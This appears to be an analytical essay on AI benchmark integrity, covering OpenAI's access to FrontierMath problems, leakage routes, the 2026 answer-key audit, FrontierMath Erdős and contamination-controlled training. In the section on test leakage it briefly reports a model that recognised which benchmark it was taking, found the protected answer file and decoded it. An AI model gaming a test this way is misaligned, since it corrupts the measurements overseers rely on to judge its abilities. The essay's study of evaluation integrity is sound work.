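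### What the funder could see

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and most of the mathematicians who wrote it did not know. Their agreements covered only keeping the problems secret, and most of them believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI's role became public on December 20, 2024, the day the company announced its o3 model and the model's score of about 25% on FrontierMath.

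A month later, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned the first 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch AI was also preparing a held-out set of about 50 problems and would give OpenAI the questions but not the solutions. That set did not exist when OpenAI announced o3's score, so nobody could use it to check the score.

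By March 2026, OpenAI's access to the private problems was as follows:

| Part of FrontierMath | Private problems | Questions OpenAI had | Solutions OpenAI had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

OpenAI had every question in Tiers 1–3 but lacked the solutions to 53 of them, so it could in principle have hired mathematicians to solve those. In Tier 4, Epoch AI withheld both the questions and the solutions for 20 problems.

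Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said in a reply to the LessWrong post that OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch not to train models on the problems. People at OpenAI have also said that they did not train on the problems or use them to guide the development of o1 or o3. Several readers wanted the agreement in writing, and one contributor pointed out that even a written agreement would be hard to check.

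Even under a ban on training, a developer that holds the questions and answers can raise its published score by testing every experimental version of a model and keeping the one that scores best. Suppose a company compares 20 versions, each of which would solve half of such problems in the long run, on the 237 problems with solutions. The standard error of each score is about 3.2 points. The best of 20 independent scores will be on average about 1.9 standard errors above the true value, so the company will publish roughly 56% for a model whose real rate is 50%. In practice the same problems are hard for the different versions, which would make their scores vary less and the overstatement smaller.

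### Scores on held-out and accessible problems

If OpenAI's access to some of the problems had helped its models, they should do better on those problems than on the rest. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, along with the March 2026 report on GPT-5.4, give figures for three models.

| Model and tier | Problems OpenAI could see | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
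| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, solved in at least one of two runs | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

In Tier 4, all three models did better on the held-out problems, which OpenAI had never received. Epoch AI described the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting", which seems right. By an exact test, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time if both groups of problems were equally hard. The most likely explanation is that the held-out problems happened to be easier. The three models' results are not independent evidence for this, because the models answered the same 48 problems.

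The Tiers 1–3 result is the reverse, with scores 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the held-out problems. The standard error of that difference is about 7.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from 5 points lower to 25 points higher. A held-out portion of this size could reveal that a model had memorized most of the solutions, but it would usually be too small to detect the 6-point gain in the example of the 20 versions.

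A model from another company would be a useful control, just as an older model is in a comparison across a training cutoff. Anthropic had access to neither group of problems, so if a Claude model also scored 30 points higher on the held-out part of Tier 4, the difference would have to come from the problems themselves.

### A fresh copy of a public test

A private set can also show how far a public one has leaked. In 2021, OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school arithmetic problems. In 2024, Scale AI paid people to write about 1,200 new problems of the same kind and difficulty, without help from language models. It called the new set GSM1k and kept it private. A model that can do the arithmetic, rather than recalling the answers, should score about the same on both.

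Some model families consistently scored lower on the new problems, by up to about 8 points, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Scale AI also measured how readily each model could generate the public problems word for word. Models that did so more readily tended to have larger drops, although this explained only about a third of the variation (squared rank correlation of 0.36). This pattern makes it harder to attribute the drops to a difference in difficulty between the two sets of problems.

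A newer comparison shows a larger drop but is less controlled. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the score of OpenAI's model fell from 100% to 39% when a cybersecurity benchmark was rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Descriptions of old vulnerabilities are public, so the model could have recalled them. But the new tasks may also be harder, and nobody matched the two sets for difficulty as Scale AI tried to.

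Humanity's Last Exam published about 2,500 questions and kept others private from the start, so that a model that had learned the public answers could be detected by its much higher score on the public questions.

### What leaves the evaluator's hands during a test

A company can keep its questions private by testing a model on its own computers, but most leading models run only on their developers' servers. When Epoch AI had technical trouble with the usual connection in January 2026, it tested GPT-5.2 Pro by entering the Tier 4 problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. Text from all 48 problems, including the 20 held out from OpenAI, therefore passed through OpenAI's servers, though the answer key did not. After such a test, "held out" means that the evaluator has not given the developer the questions outside the test and trusts it not to look for them in its records.

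People disagree about how large this risk is. One commenter on the LessWrong post at first thought it quite unlikely that a company would search its records for test questions, because of privacy rules and the chance that an employee would expose the search. He later put the odds against it at only "at least 2:1". The questions can also get into the training data by accident if a company trains on users' conversations and nobody remembers to exclude an evaluator's account.

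If anyone can download a model, the evaluator can choose where to run it. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company, Fireworks, instead of sending the problems to DeepSeek. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that Fireworks had a very high error rate, so Epoch AI tested the model on only 100 randomly chosen problems from Tiers 1–3, which made the score less precise.

ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzle tests, divides its hidden tasks by how exposed they are. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has 120 "semi-private" tasks for testing commercial models and another 120 private ones. Only contest entries that run offline on machines the organisers control receive the private tasks, so a leak from a commercial test would not expose them.

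A model with a web browser can also find answers online. FrontierMath allows web search, on the grounds that its problems are not online and that looking up papers is a legitimate part of research. The 2011 preprint shows that looking up papers can shorten the work on a problem, but the risk is far greater for benchmarks whose answer files are public. In 2025, researchers at Scale AI examined the records of AI search agents on three benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam. For about 3% of questions, the agents found a copy of the benchmark with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%.

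Three per cent would barely change a typical score, but it could decide which of two close competitors comes first. Blocking one site does little to stop an agent from finding copies elsewhere, and a more capable agent will search harder. At least one model has identified which benchmark it was taking, located the protected answer file and decoded it. Unlike most search leaks in backtests, a decoded file can give the agent the complete answer key.

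### What a published score reveals

A score reveals information about the answers even if the evaluator publishes nothing else. If a test of 100 yes-or-no questions reports only the total, a contestant can submit a full set of answers, then change the first one and submit again. The total rises if the new answer is right and falls if the old one was. Repeating this for each question reveals the whole key in about 100 submissions. FrontierMath's answers resist this method because a contestant who learns that a 12-digit number is wrong still doesn't know the right one.

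Few contestants would be so systematic, but many small adjustments can have a similar effect. The first ARC-AGI contests used the same 100 hidden tasks for years, and by 2024 the organisers had reported roughly 10,000 scores on them. A contestant could learn a little from each score about whether the latest change had helped on those tasks. Organisers can reduce the problem by limiting submissions, or by showing scores on one group of tasks during the contest and deciding the winner on another.

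A published score may also come from a different test than the benchmark's name suggests. OpenAI reported 32% on FrontierMath for o3-mini, while Epoch AI measured 11%. A commenter complains about this gap in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used better software around the model, allowed it more computing time, or tested it on an earlier set of 180 problems rather than the 290 that Epoch AI used.

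The same difficulty recurred in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 99.9%, but noze contrasts this with 63% from the organisation that runs the test. On FrontierMath Tier 4, however, OpenAI's 98% is Epoch AI's own 97.6%, rounded. Gaps like those for o3-mini and ARC-AGI-3 can arise without cheating, because a model's score depends heavily on its tools and time limits. But a reader can't interpret a developer's figure without knowing which problems and settings produced it.

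### The 2026 audit of FrontierMath

The 2024 reviewers expected few mistakes in FrontierMath. A second review of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20, and Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cites an estimate of 7% from the original release. Epoch AI corrected individual errors as they turned up. On May 11, 2026, it announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

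Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports a higher final figure, with errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4, which left 338 in total. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that all scores rose but the ranking of models stayed similar.

Some of the increases were very large. The earlier Tiers 1–3 figure below comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. The earlier Tier 4 figure for GPT-5.5 Pro and the later one for GPT-5 Pro come from LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Most of the others come from *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a compilation by the consultancy Digital Applied.

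| Model | Part | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Tier 4 | 39.6% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Tier 4 | 35.4% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 13% | 19.5% |

The pairs are only roughly comparable, because the runs differed in date and probably in settings. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives about 75% for GPT-5.5 on the corrected Tier 4. In Tiers 1–3, however, errors in 128 of the 300 problems account for most of the change. About 57% of the problems were sound, so a model that solved 88% of those and got no credit on the others would have scored about 50% on the old version. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52.4%, close to the maximum of about 57% that the answer key allowed.

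The faulty key also provides some evidence about leakage. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. If GPT-5.5 Pro had memorized them, it would have earned credit for repeating their mistakes, as models could on the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its score could then have been far above 57%, and it would have lost points when Epoch AI corrected the key, but it gained 35 points. That makes large-scale recall of the old solutions very unlikely, though it doesn't rule out a smaller advantage from using scores to choose between versions of a model.

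After the correction, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. OpenAI's exclusive access cannot have helped a competitor's model, so high scores are possible without that access.

Secrecy probably helped the errors survive. Only the author, a few reviewers and OpenAI could compare a problem with its solution, and few people have the expertise to notice a small mistake. On a public test, anyone whose model kept failing a question could have checked the answer key. For example, on one of FrontierMath's few public problems, several models had been giving 281718171540, which Epoch AI had marked wrong. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that the problem contained an error and that 281718171540 was the right answer to the question as written.

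When models from different companies agree on a 12-digit number, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. Evaluators can check for such agreement without publishing anything. But agreement doesn't prove the answer is correct, because models can make the same mistake. The person who wrote one unsolved Tier 4 problem thinks models get it wrong by making a plausible assumption without trying to prove it.

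Publication would not have guaranteed a quick correction. The faulty public problem had been online for months, and SWE-bench Verified was public for a year and a half before OpenAI reported how many of its tests were unfair. AI assistance seems to be why Epoch AI found the errors, which suggests that the owners of other old private benchmarks should repeat their reviews.

### How well the safeguards work

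Each common safeguard deals with one or two of these routes.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | The developer keeps the questions after a test | The evaluator has to trust the agreement, and some models are unavailable under it |
| Testing by the evaluator | The developer chooses favourable problems or settings, or sees the answers | The questions usually still reach the developer's servers |
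| Single use | One test gives away answers to the next | Each test needs new questions |
| Sealed or encrypted answers | Answers leak early, or the organiser changes them after seeing the results | A sealed answer can be wrong |
| Staged release | Mistakes stay hidden for good | The published part is unsafe for later models |

Having the evaluator run the test probably gives the most protection for the least money, since it keeps the answer key away from the developer and makes scores comparable. But it also introduces errors. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on the original Tier 4, network failures affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally had to count those as wrong.

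Zero retention is worth asking for, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to honor it. Of these arrangements, only running a downloaded model on the evaluator's own machines avoids that reliance, and the strongest models are seldom available to download.

Using an answer set only once is the hardest safeguard to sustain. One commenter on the LessWrong post estimated that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million, based on job advertisements that offered $300 to $1,000 a problem. Replacing it after every test would be too expensive to be practical. Sets as small as First Proof's are affordable but give imprecise results.

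Ownership also affects who can get access, though it is not a technical safeguard. Epoch AI is the sole owner of a later set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, and sells anyone access to the programs that check solutions. Only OpenAI has bought access so far, but the terms are public and no company can block others from buying it.

### Secrecy or outside checking

The best argument for secrecy is that publication cannot be undone. Once the problems and solutions are online, they can enter the training data of every later model, and nobody can remove them from a model that has learned them. The owner of a private set, by contrast, can correct errors in it and run the models again, as Epoch AI did. Evaluators can also use a private set to compare models released years apart.

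The best argument for outside checking is that a secret answer key can be badly wrong while everyone treats its scores as facts. For 19 months, companies and journalists quoted FrontierMath results to a fraction of a percentage point, even though about two in five problems had errors. Mathematicians with no stake in the benchmark were best placed to find the mistakes, but they were not allowed to look. Leakage usually inflates scores, but here secrecy made models look much worse than they were, which is no less misleading for anyone using the scores to judge how fast AI is improving.

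Outside checking can provide much of its benefit without full publication of the answer set. An evaluator could pay independent mathematicians to solve a random sample of the problems without seeing the key, then compare their answers with it. A sample of 50 would be enough to distinguish a 7% error rate from a 42% one. This is slow and expensive for research-level problems, but the scores are hard to interpret without it.

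Keeping a test private also has little benefit once the best models can solve nearly all of it. In Epoch AI's tests of the corrected Tier 4, GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 100%, GPT-6 Astra 97.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 95% by October 2026, according to LLM Reference. Publishing Tier 4 now would let mathematicians check the answer key and see how models solved the problems, though Epoch AI might need the agreement of OpenAI, which commissioned it.

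## Open problems with no known answer

Open problems are the strictest test of whether a model copies its answers. As far as mathematicians know, nobody has yet found a solution that could have been sold to a developer or pasted into a chatbot. But the graders don't know the answer either, and sometimes a problem is considered open only because mathematicians have forgotten the paper that solved it.

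### Grading without an answer key

Grading is easiest when a computer can check the answer. The Jacobian conjecture, for example, said that if a map built from polynomials has a Jacobian determinant that is a constant other than zero, another polynomial map can undo it. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic presented a counterexample in three dimensions, which he said he found using Claude Fable 5. In *Brute intelligence*, benn quotes Terence Tao's remark that it "appears like a massive miracle". Checking it takes no insight, because a computer can multiply out the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means nothing can undo it.

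Epoch AI built the benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems from 50 problems whose solutions a program can check. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), each model gets four attempts per problem and may search the web, and a solution counts towards the main score only after a mathematician confirms it. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most research questions can't be put in a form that a program can check this way, because they ask for a proof that something always holds. The programs also can't confirm that a problem has no solution, and Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the 50 problems are unsolvable as posed. In July it removed two problems because their programs might have missed a correct solution.

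Expert reviewers can judge any kind of proof and notice what it borrows, as First Proof's referees did. But they have to review each new system's proofs from scratch, and there are too few reviewers. Tao notes that websites of unsolved problems already hold dozens of AI-written proofs, many probably correct, and that a substantial number have no expert volunteer to check them.

A formal proof avoids this bottleneck. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Nobody has to understand the proof to know that it is right, but people have to check the statement, because a model can prove something other than what mathematicians meant. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an AI agent that worked on a claim about the "density" of a set of numbers. The agent disproved the claim under one definition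 of density and proved it under another, while a third version remained open.

Formal proofs can also be very long. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the proof took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean.

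### Problems that only looked open

The unit distance conjecture is one of many questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom's website, erdosproblems.com, lists 1,217 of them. In August 2026 it listed 652 as unsolved, which in practice means that nobody had told Bloom about a solution.

In autumn 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney typed an Erdős problem into ChatGPT, which pointed him to a paper with the answer. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used it to find forgotten solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, presented these finds as GPT-5's own solutions in a post that he later deleted. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the backlash against the company. Over the following months, AI tools helped to get about 100 Erdős problems marked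 as solved, mostly by finding old papers. This work is useful, but a test that scored it as problem-solving would have rewarded models for recall or a good literature search.

Problem 281, which Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980, is harder to classify. Early in 2026, Neel Somani obtained a proof from an AI model, using ergodic theory (the study of how systems behave on average over long periods). Another contributor to the website, KoishiChan, then noticed that an old theorem by Rogers made the problem easy. Only three later papers seem to have cited that theorem, and it doesn't appear to be available online. So although the problem had been almost solved for decades, the model probably didn't copy the solution.

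Other problems stay open because hardly anyone has tried them. Tao said another early AI solution relied on widely known methods, and that mathematicians had agreed on what the problem meant only about a month earlier. Bloom called the solution "not a very high-level piece of research", but told The Star (*Does AI create new ideas, or just repeat old ones?*, 2026) that he would advise a graduate student with the same solution to submit it to a journal.

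These cases differ in what Tao calls a problem's "degree of contamination" with earlier literature, which he says announcements of AI proofs frequently leave out. Adamczewski and Bloom build on this phrase in their spectrum, described earlier, which runs from reproducing a published solution to recombining known techniques. Reciting one of the forgotten papers would be reproduction. Problem 281 falls somewhere in between, because it had a short solution based on published work but the model solved it a different way.

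Tao had also ranked the Erdős solutions himself, by how much of the work AI did. In January 2026, Tao described four groups:

1. Solutions that AI found entirely by itself were short and mostly followed a standard technique. In many cases, someone later found a very similar result in the literature.
2. AI improved existing solutions, for instance by extending a partial one to the whole problem.
3. People and AI worked together closely, with AI supplying key steps, and reached moderately new results.
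4. People wrote difficult papers by mostly traditional means and used AI for code, calculations or pictures.

At that point, the more AI contributed to a solution, the less original the solution tended to be. The proofs of the following months did not follow that pattern.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Bloom built their benchmark from problems that experts had already worked on hard. A forgotten solution is much less likely for a famous conjecture than for an obscure one, and so is an easy solution that everyone overlooked. The test, which Epoch AI announced on September 1, 2026, works as follows:

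1. Bloom chose 65 of the 652 open problems. He required that a solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.
2. The organisers expressed these as 68 statements in Lean. Fifty came from an existing library, and AI wrote the other 18, which Bloom reviewed.
3. A model works on each statement once, without human help, until it succeeds or reaches $300 of computing or 72 hours. It has no network access, but it can use Lean, algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 pure mathematics papers from up to 2022.
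4. A separate program checks the submission on an isolated system. It accepts only a proof of the exact statement or of its negation, using standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel again.

The test allows known methods, since the model can consult an offline library. It excludes known answers, as well as hints from anyone who might be working on the problems at the time.

At launch, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, and nor did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but at $405 this exceeded the limit. (OpenAI hadn't yet published its prices, so the software had underestimated what Astra was spending.)

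Two successes are too few to rank the models. The Wilson interval is about 1% to 10% for 2 out of 68 and 0% to about 5% for 0 out of 68. But Astra's successes were not flukes. Epoch AI also gave it further attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved five problems across all attempts.

| Problem | What Erdős and others asked | Astra's result | Successful attempts | Bloom on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
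| 1 | How tightly can whole numbers be packed if no two subsets have the same sum? | Disproved the conjectured limit | 2 of 4 | Uses linear algebra; he finds lattices a more natural setting |
| 74 | Can a graph that is very nearly two-colourable need infinitely many colours? | No, three are enough | 6 of 6 | Elementary, by induction |
| 126 | Must the sums of pairs from a large set have many different prime factors? | Yes | 4 of 4 | Elementary and reasonably short |
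| 548 | Does a graph with enough edges contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | Surprisingly short and elegant |
| 571 | Does every fractional growth rate in a certain range occur for some graph? | Yes | 1 of 3 | The most difficult; its relation to earlier work is still unclear |

Repeated solutions to the same problem are also evidence about copying. A model reciting one forgotten paper would be more likely to give the same argument each time. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. The two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same, but this is less informative because a model may prefer one approach.

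Requiring Lean probably makes the scores too low. A model may find a correct argument and then run out of money while formalizing it, especially if the argument uses standard theorems that Lean's library lacks.

Epoch AI's page for the benchmark listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29. The count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it is not a score for any model. OpenAI released many of the solutions at once that month, in a set of more than 700 papers.

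Each published solution may enter the training data of later models. Epoch AI's remedy is to drop any problem solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the problems that remain. In late October, all 68 problems still qualified, because the latest stated cutoff of any model tested was June 2026 and nobody had known a solution to any of the problems before August. Stated cutoffs can be wrong, and the financial questions described earlier suggest that Astra's knowledge runs about a month past its stated cutoff, but that is still before August.

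For a newer model trained on text up to November 2026, the rule would remove at least the 17 solved problems, leaving 51 or fewer. The removed problems would include both that Astra officially solved, so Astra and every other early model would score zero on the rest. Comparing scores could then show that the newer model had solved something nobody else had, but not how much better it was than Astra.

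### What was new in the AI proofs

In the summer of 2026, Epoch AI wrote that even the most impressive AI contributions to mathematics had so far "consisted of applying known techniques". That description can cover a wide range of work, as three proofs show.

That spring, an amateur mathematician, Liam Price, had given GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of a 60-year-old Erdős problem about sets of whole numbers that generalize the primes, and the model solved it. Physics World reports that earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems had used standard techniques, but this one took an entirely different approach. Mathematicians had followed Erdős in translating the problem into probability, while the model worked with the whole numbers directly. Tao thinks the proof brought out a closer connection between the structure of whole numbers and Markov processes (random processes in which each step depends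 only on the current state) than anyone had made explicit, though in retrospect he could find hints of it in older papers.

Astra's proof of problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is short enough to outline. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some of the pairs, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture says that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree on k points, provided n is at least k. The proof considers every possible ordering of the n points and counts how often an edge joins the first point to the point in position j, for every j from 2 to n. In a graph with m edges, the total is

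2m(n − 1)!

For any tree T on k points, an argument by induction shows that this total is at most

C(T) + (k − 2)n!

where C(T) counts the cases in which the first j points contain a copy of T rooted at the first point. If the graph contains no copy of T, then C(T) is zero. That gives 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, or m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a graph with more edges must contain T.

Counting arguments and induction are among the oldest tools in the subject, and every expert on the conjecture knew them, but for more than 60 years no expert published this way of combining them. The proof is therefore good evidence that a model can use familiar methods to find an answer no expert had.

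The most celebrated result in OpenAI's October release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. The important zeros lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, then still unproved, says that they all have real part 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver at the edge of the strip, which narrows farther along the strip. The new proof excludes every zero with real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that it would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

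Opinions of its methods are less favorable. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, quote one verdict on its originality, "nothing much", but add a question mark. The proof includes a new sieve, a tool for sorting whole numbers by their prime factors, but its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. According to Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, the proof rewrites a sum over whole numbers in terms of cubic Gauss sums, then uses a symmetry of those sums that Kubota and Patterson had studied decades earlier. This leads to a different family of sums, for which a strong bound on average was already known. Xie classifies the proof as a new combination, close to something new.

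Xie surveyed 38 of the release's 372 groups of papers and often found established methods applied in new settings. For example, a 1983 theorem about maps without fixed points helps settle a famous question about Thompson's group F. Xie also listed "rediscovery without citation" as a recurring pattern and found no new theory on the scale of the great human ones. These judgements are provisional because they come from AI readings of the papers. "New" means that the AI found no precedent, and for some papers it made no fresh search. Such a search would have missed Rogers's theorem.

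Roman Sauer could judge one case of borrowing himself because the model had used his own trick. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes the trick, which he has used several times and which replaces a geometric shape with a related object from ergodic theory. It appeared in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart", and Sauer called both solutions deeply creative. They are a clear case of inherited expertise because the model applied a specialist's published method, though to problems where he had not used it.

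### How many problems the models tried

A list of solved problems doesn't show how often a model fails. A developer whose model solves only one open problem in 400 could still announce ten solutions after trying 4,000. Tao complains that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't disclose the number of attempts or the cost.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented what it called a selection of results. The company said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated an unconfirmed rumour that there were about 500 problems in all, which would make the success rate 2%.

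OpenAI was more open in October, when it said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The rate depends on what counts as success:

| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any result in the release | 372 | 9% |
| A full solution, according to OpenAI | About 234 | 6% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof by October 10 | About 156 | 4% |

The counts in the last two rows are calculated from Leech and colleagues' percentages. They report that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others within days, which they consider normal for research at this level. They also contrast the 9% with the 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. This large gap suggests that the choice of problems matters as much as the model.

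The computing figures are similarly incomplete. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. That average excludes the thousands of failures, and the zeta function proof didn't come from the standard procedure.

A single correct proof shows that a model can answer a question no expert could, however many attempts failed first, because nobody arrives at a 199-page proof by guessing. The missing numbers matter more for deciding whether to spend $300 on another conjecture or for comparing two models, since both require knowing the success rate.

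Fixed lists of problems make it possible to measure a success rate. In work that predates FrontierMath Erdős, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then available in a public Lean library, and it resolved nine, or 2.5%. That is close to Astra's 3%, but Bloom's list leaves out the easy problems. At Astra's rate, a solution costs roughly $10,000, including failed attempts. The extra attempts brought the number of solved problems to five, at a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 each. Adamczewski and Bloom also report that 172 completed attempts on 56 other problems produced no proofs.

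## Controlling what the model has read

A solution to an open problem can still rely on published methods, as in the two OpenAI proofs that used Sauer's trick. Choosing different questions cannot remove those methods from the training text, so some researchers restrict what text they train the model on.

### Chess learned from weaker players

Chess is convenient for this because every player has a rating, so experts' games are easy to leave out. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained language models with 50 million parameters on written records of games from the website Lichess, where new players start at a rating of 1500. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character of a record, without access to a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

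Each model's rating was estimated from 300 games against the program Stockfish, set to three different strengths. The models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, well above any player in their training games. The model limited to 1500 did not exceed 1500.

The two successes depended on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely output. Suppose players in some position choose the best move 40% of the time and each of six blunders 10% of the time. At a temperature of 1, a model that imitates them perfectly also blunders 60% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it plays the best move every time, although none of the players is that reliable.

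Zhang and colleagues prove a general version. A perfect imitator of k players learns their average,

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) × Σ fᵢ(y|x)

where fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that player i chooses move y in position x. If all the players face the same positions, the imitator's expected result is the average of theirs, so it cannot beat the best of them. Lowering the temperature turns the average into a vote. The model can then beat the best player if, and only if, the most popular moves do better overall than that player's own.

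For the model limited to 1000, a temperature near zero raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The model's estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, probably because the vote avoided a serious blunder there.

A vote helps only if the voters make different mistakes. The researchers found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated groups and think this explains why the third model failed. That is plausible, but they could measure variety only in positions that came up more than 100 times, and they had only three models to compare.

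### Independent and shared errors

The arithmetic is easier to see with labellers. Suppose five labellers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 ≈ 0.84

A model that learned the labellers' answers perfectly and always gave the most likely one would also be right about 84% of the time. With enough such labellers, its accuracy would approach 100%.

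Now suppose the five are medical students who learned from the same outdated textbook, which makes them all wrong on the same 20% of questions. On the rest, each is right 87.5% of the time, so each still scores 70% overall. The majority is right on about 98% of the remaining questions, or 79% of the total. Adding more students who used the same textbook can't raise the score above 80%. Voting can even lower accuracy on some questions. If each student gets a question right only 40% of the time, a majority of five gets it right about 32% of the time.

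Whenever the model in the first example was right, at least three of the five labellers had already given the same answer, so it added no new correct answers. It could still help each labeller tell which of their own answers to trust. That is useful, but anyone with the labels could do the same by counting votes.

Chess is more complicated because most positions after about the sixteenth move occur only once in the records, so the model can't rely on the move most players chose there. It has to generalize from what players did in similar positions, but towards moves that ordinary players already find when they play well. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those of a human expert.

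A rating limit excludes stronger players' games from the training data, whereas testing on new chess puzzles would leave them in. Some expert knowledge probably still gets in, since a player rated 1000 may have memorized an opening from a grandmaster's book. The drawback is that the model can only play chess, and not very well. There is no comparable rating for people who write ordinary text.

### Models that stop at a chosen date

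Because ordinary text has dates, a developer can train a model from scratch using only text from before a chosen date. This excludes later methods and opinions as well as later answers, and the developer doesn't have to rely on another company's stated cutoff. Filtering by date doesn't remove anything that experts wrote earlier.

Economists build such models to avoid lookahead bias in backtests. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by the date a crawler collected them. A page collected in 2015 may be from the 1990s, but it can't contain news from 2016.

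Teaching the models to follow instructions could have exposed them to later knowledge, because a recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, turned the pages into questions and answers. A script therefore rejected any pair containing words that were not on the source page, apart from connecting words such as conjunctions.

The team then had the models rate 61,290 headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. When each year's headlines were rated by the model whose training data ended the year before, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the figure was 0.330 points, so hindsight may have inflated the result by about a sixth. The "lookahead premium" of 0.264 points in the paper's abstract is the return associated with the difference between the two models' ratings, not the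 amount by which a backtest would overstate the effect.

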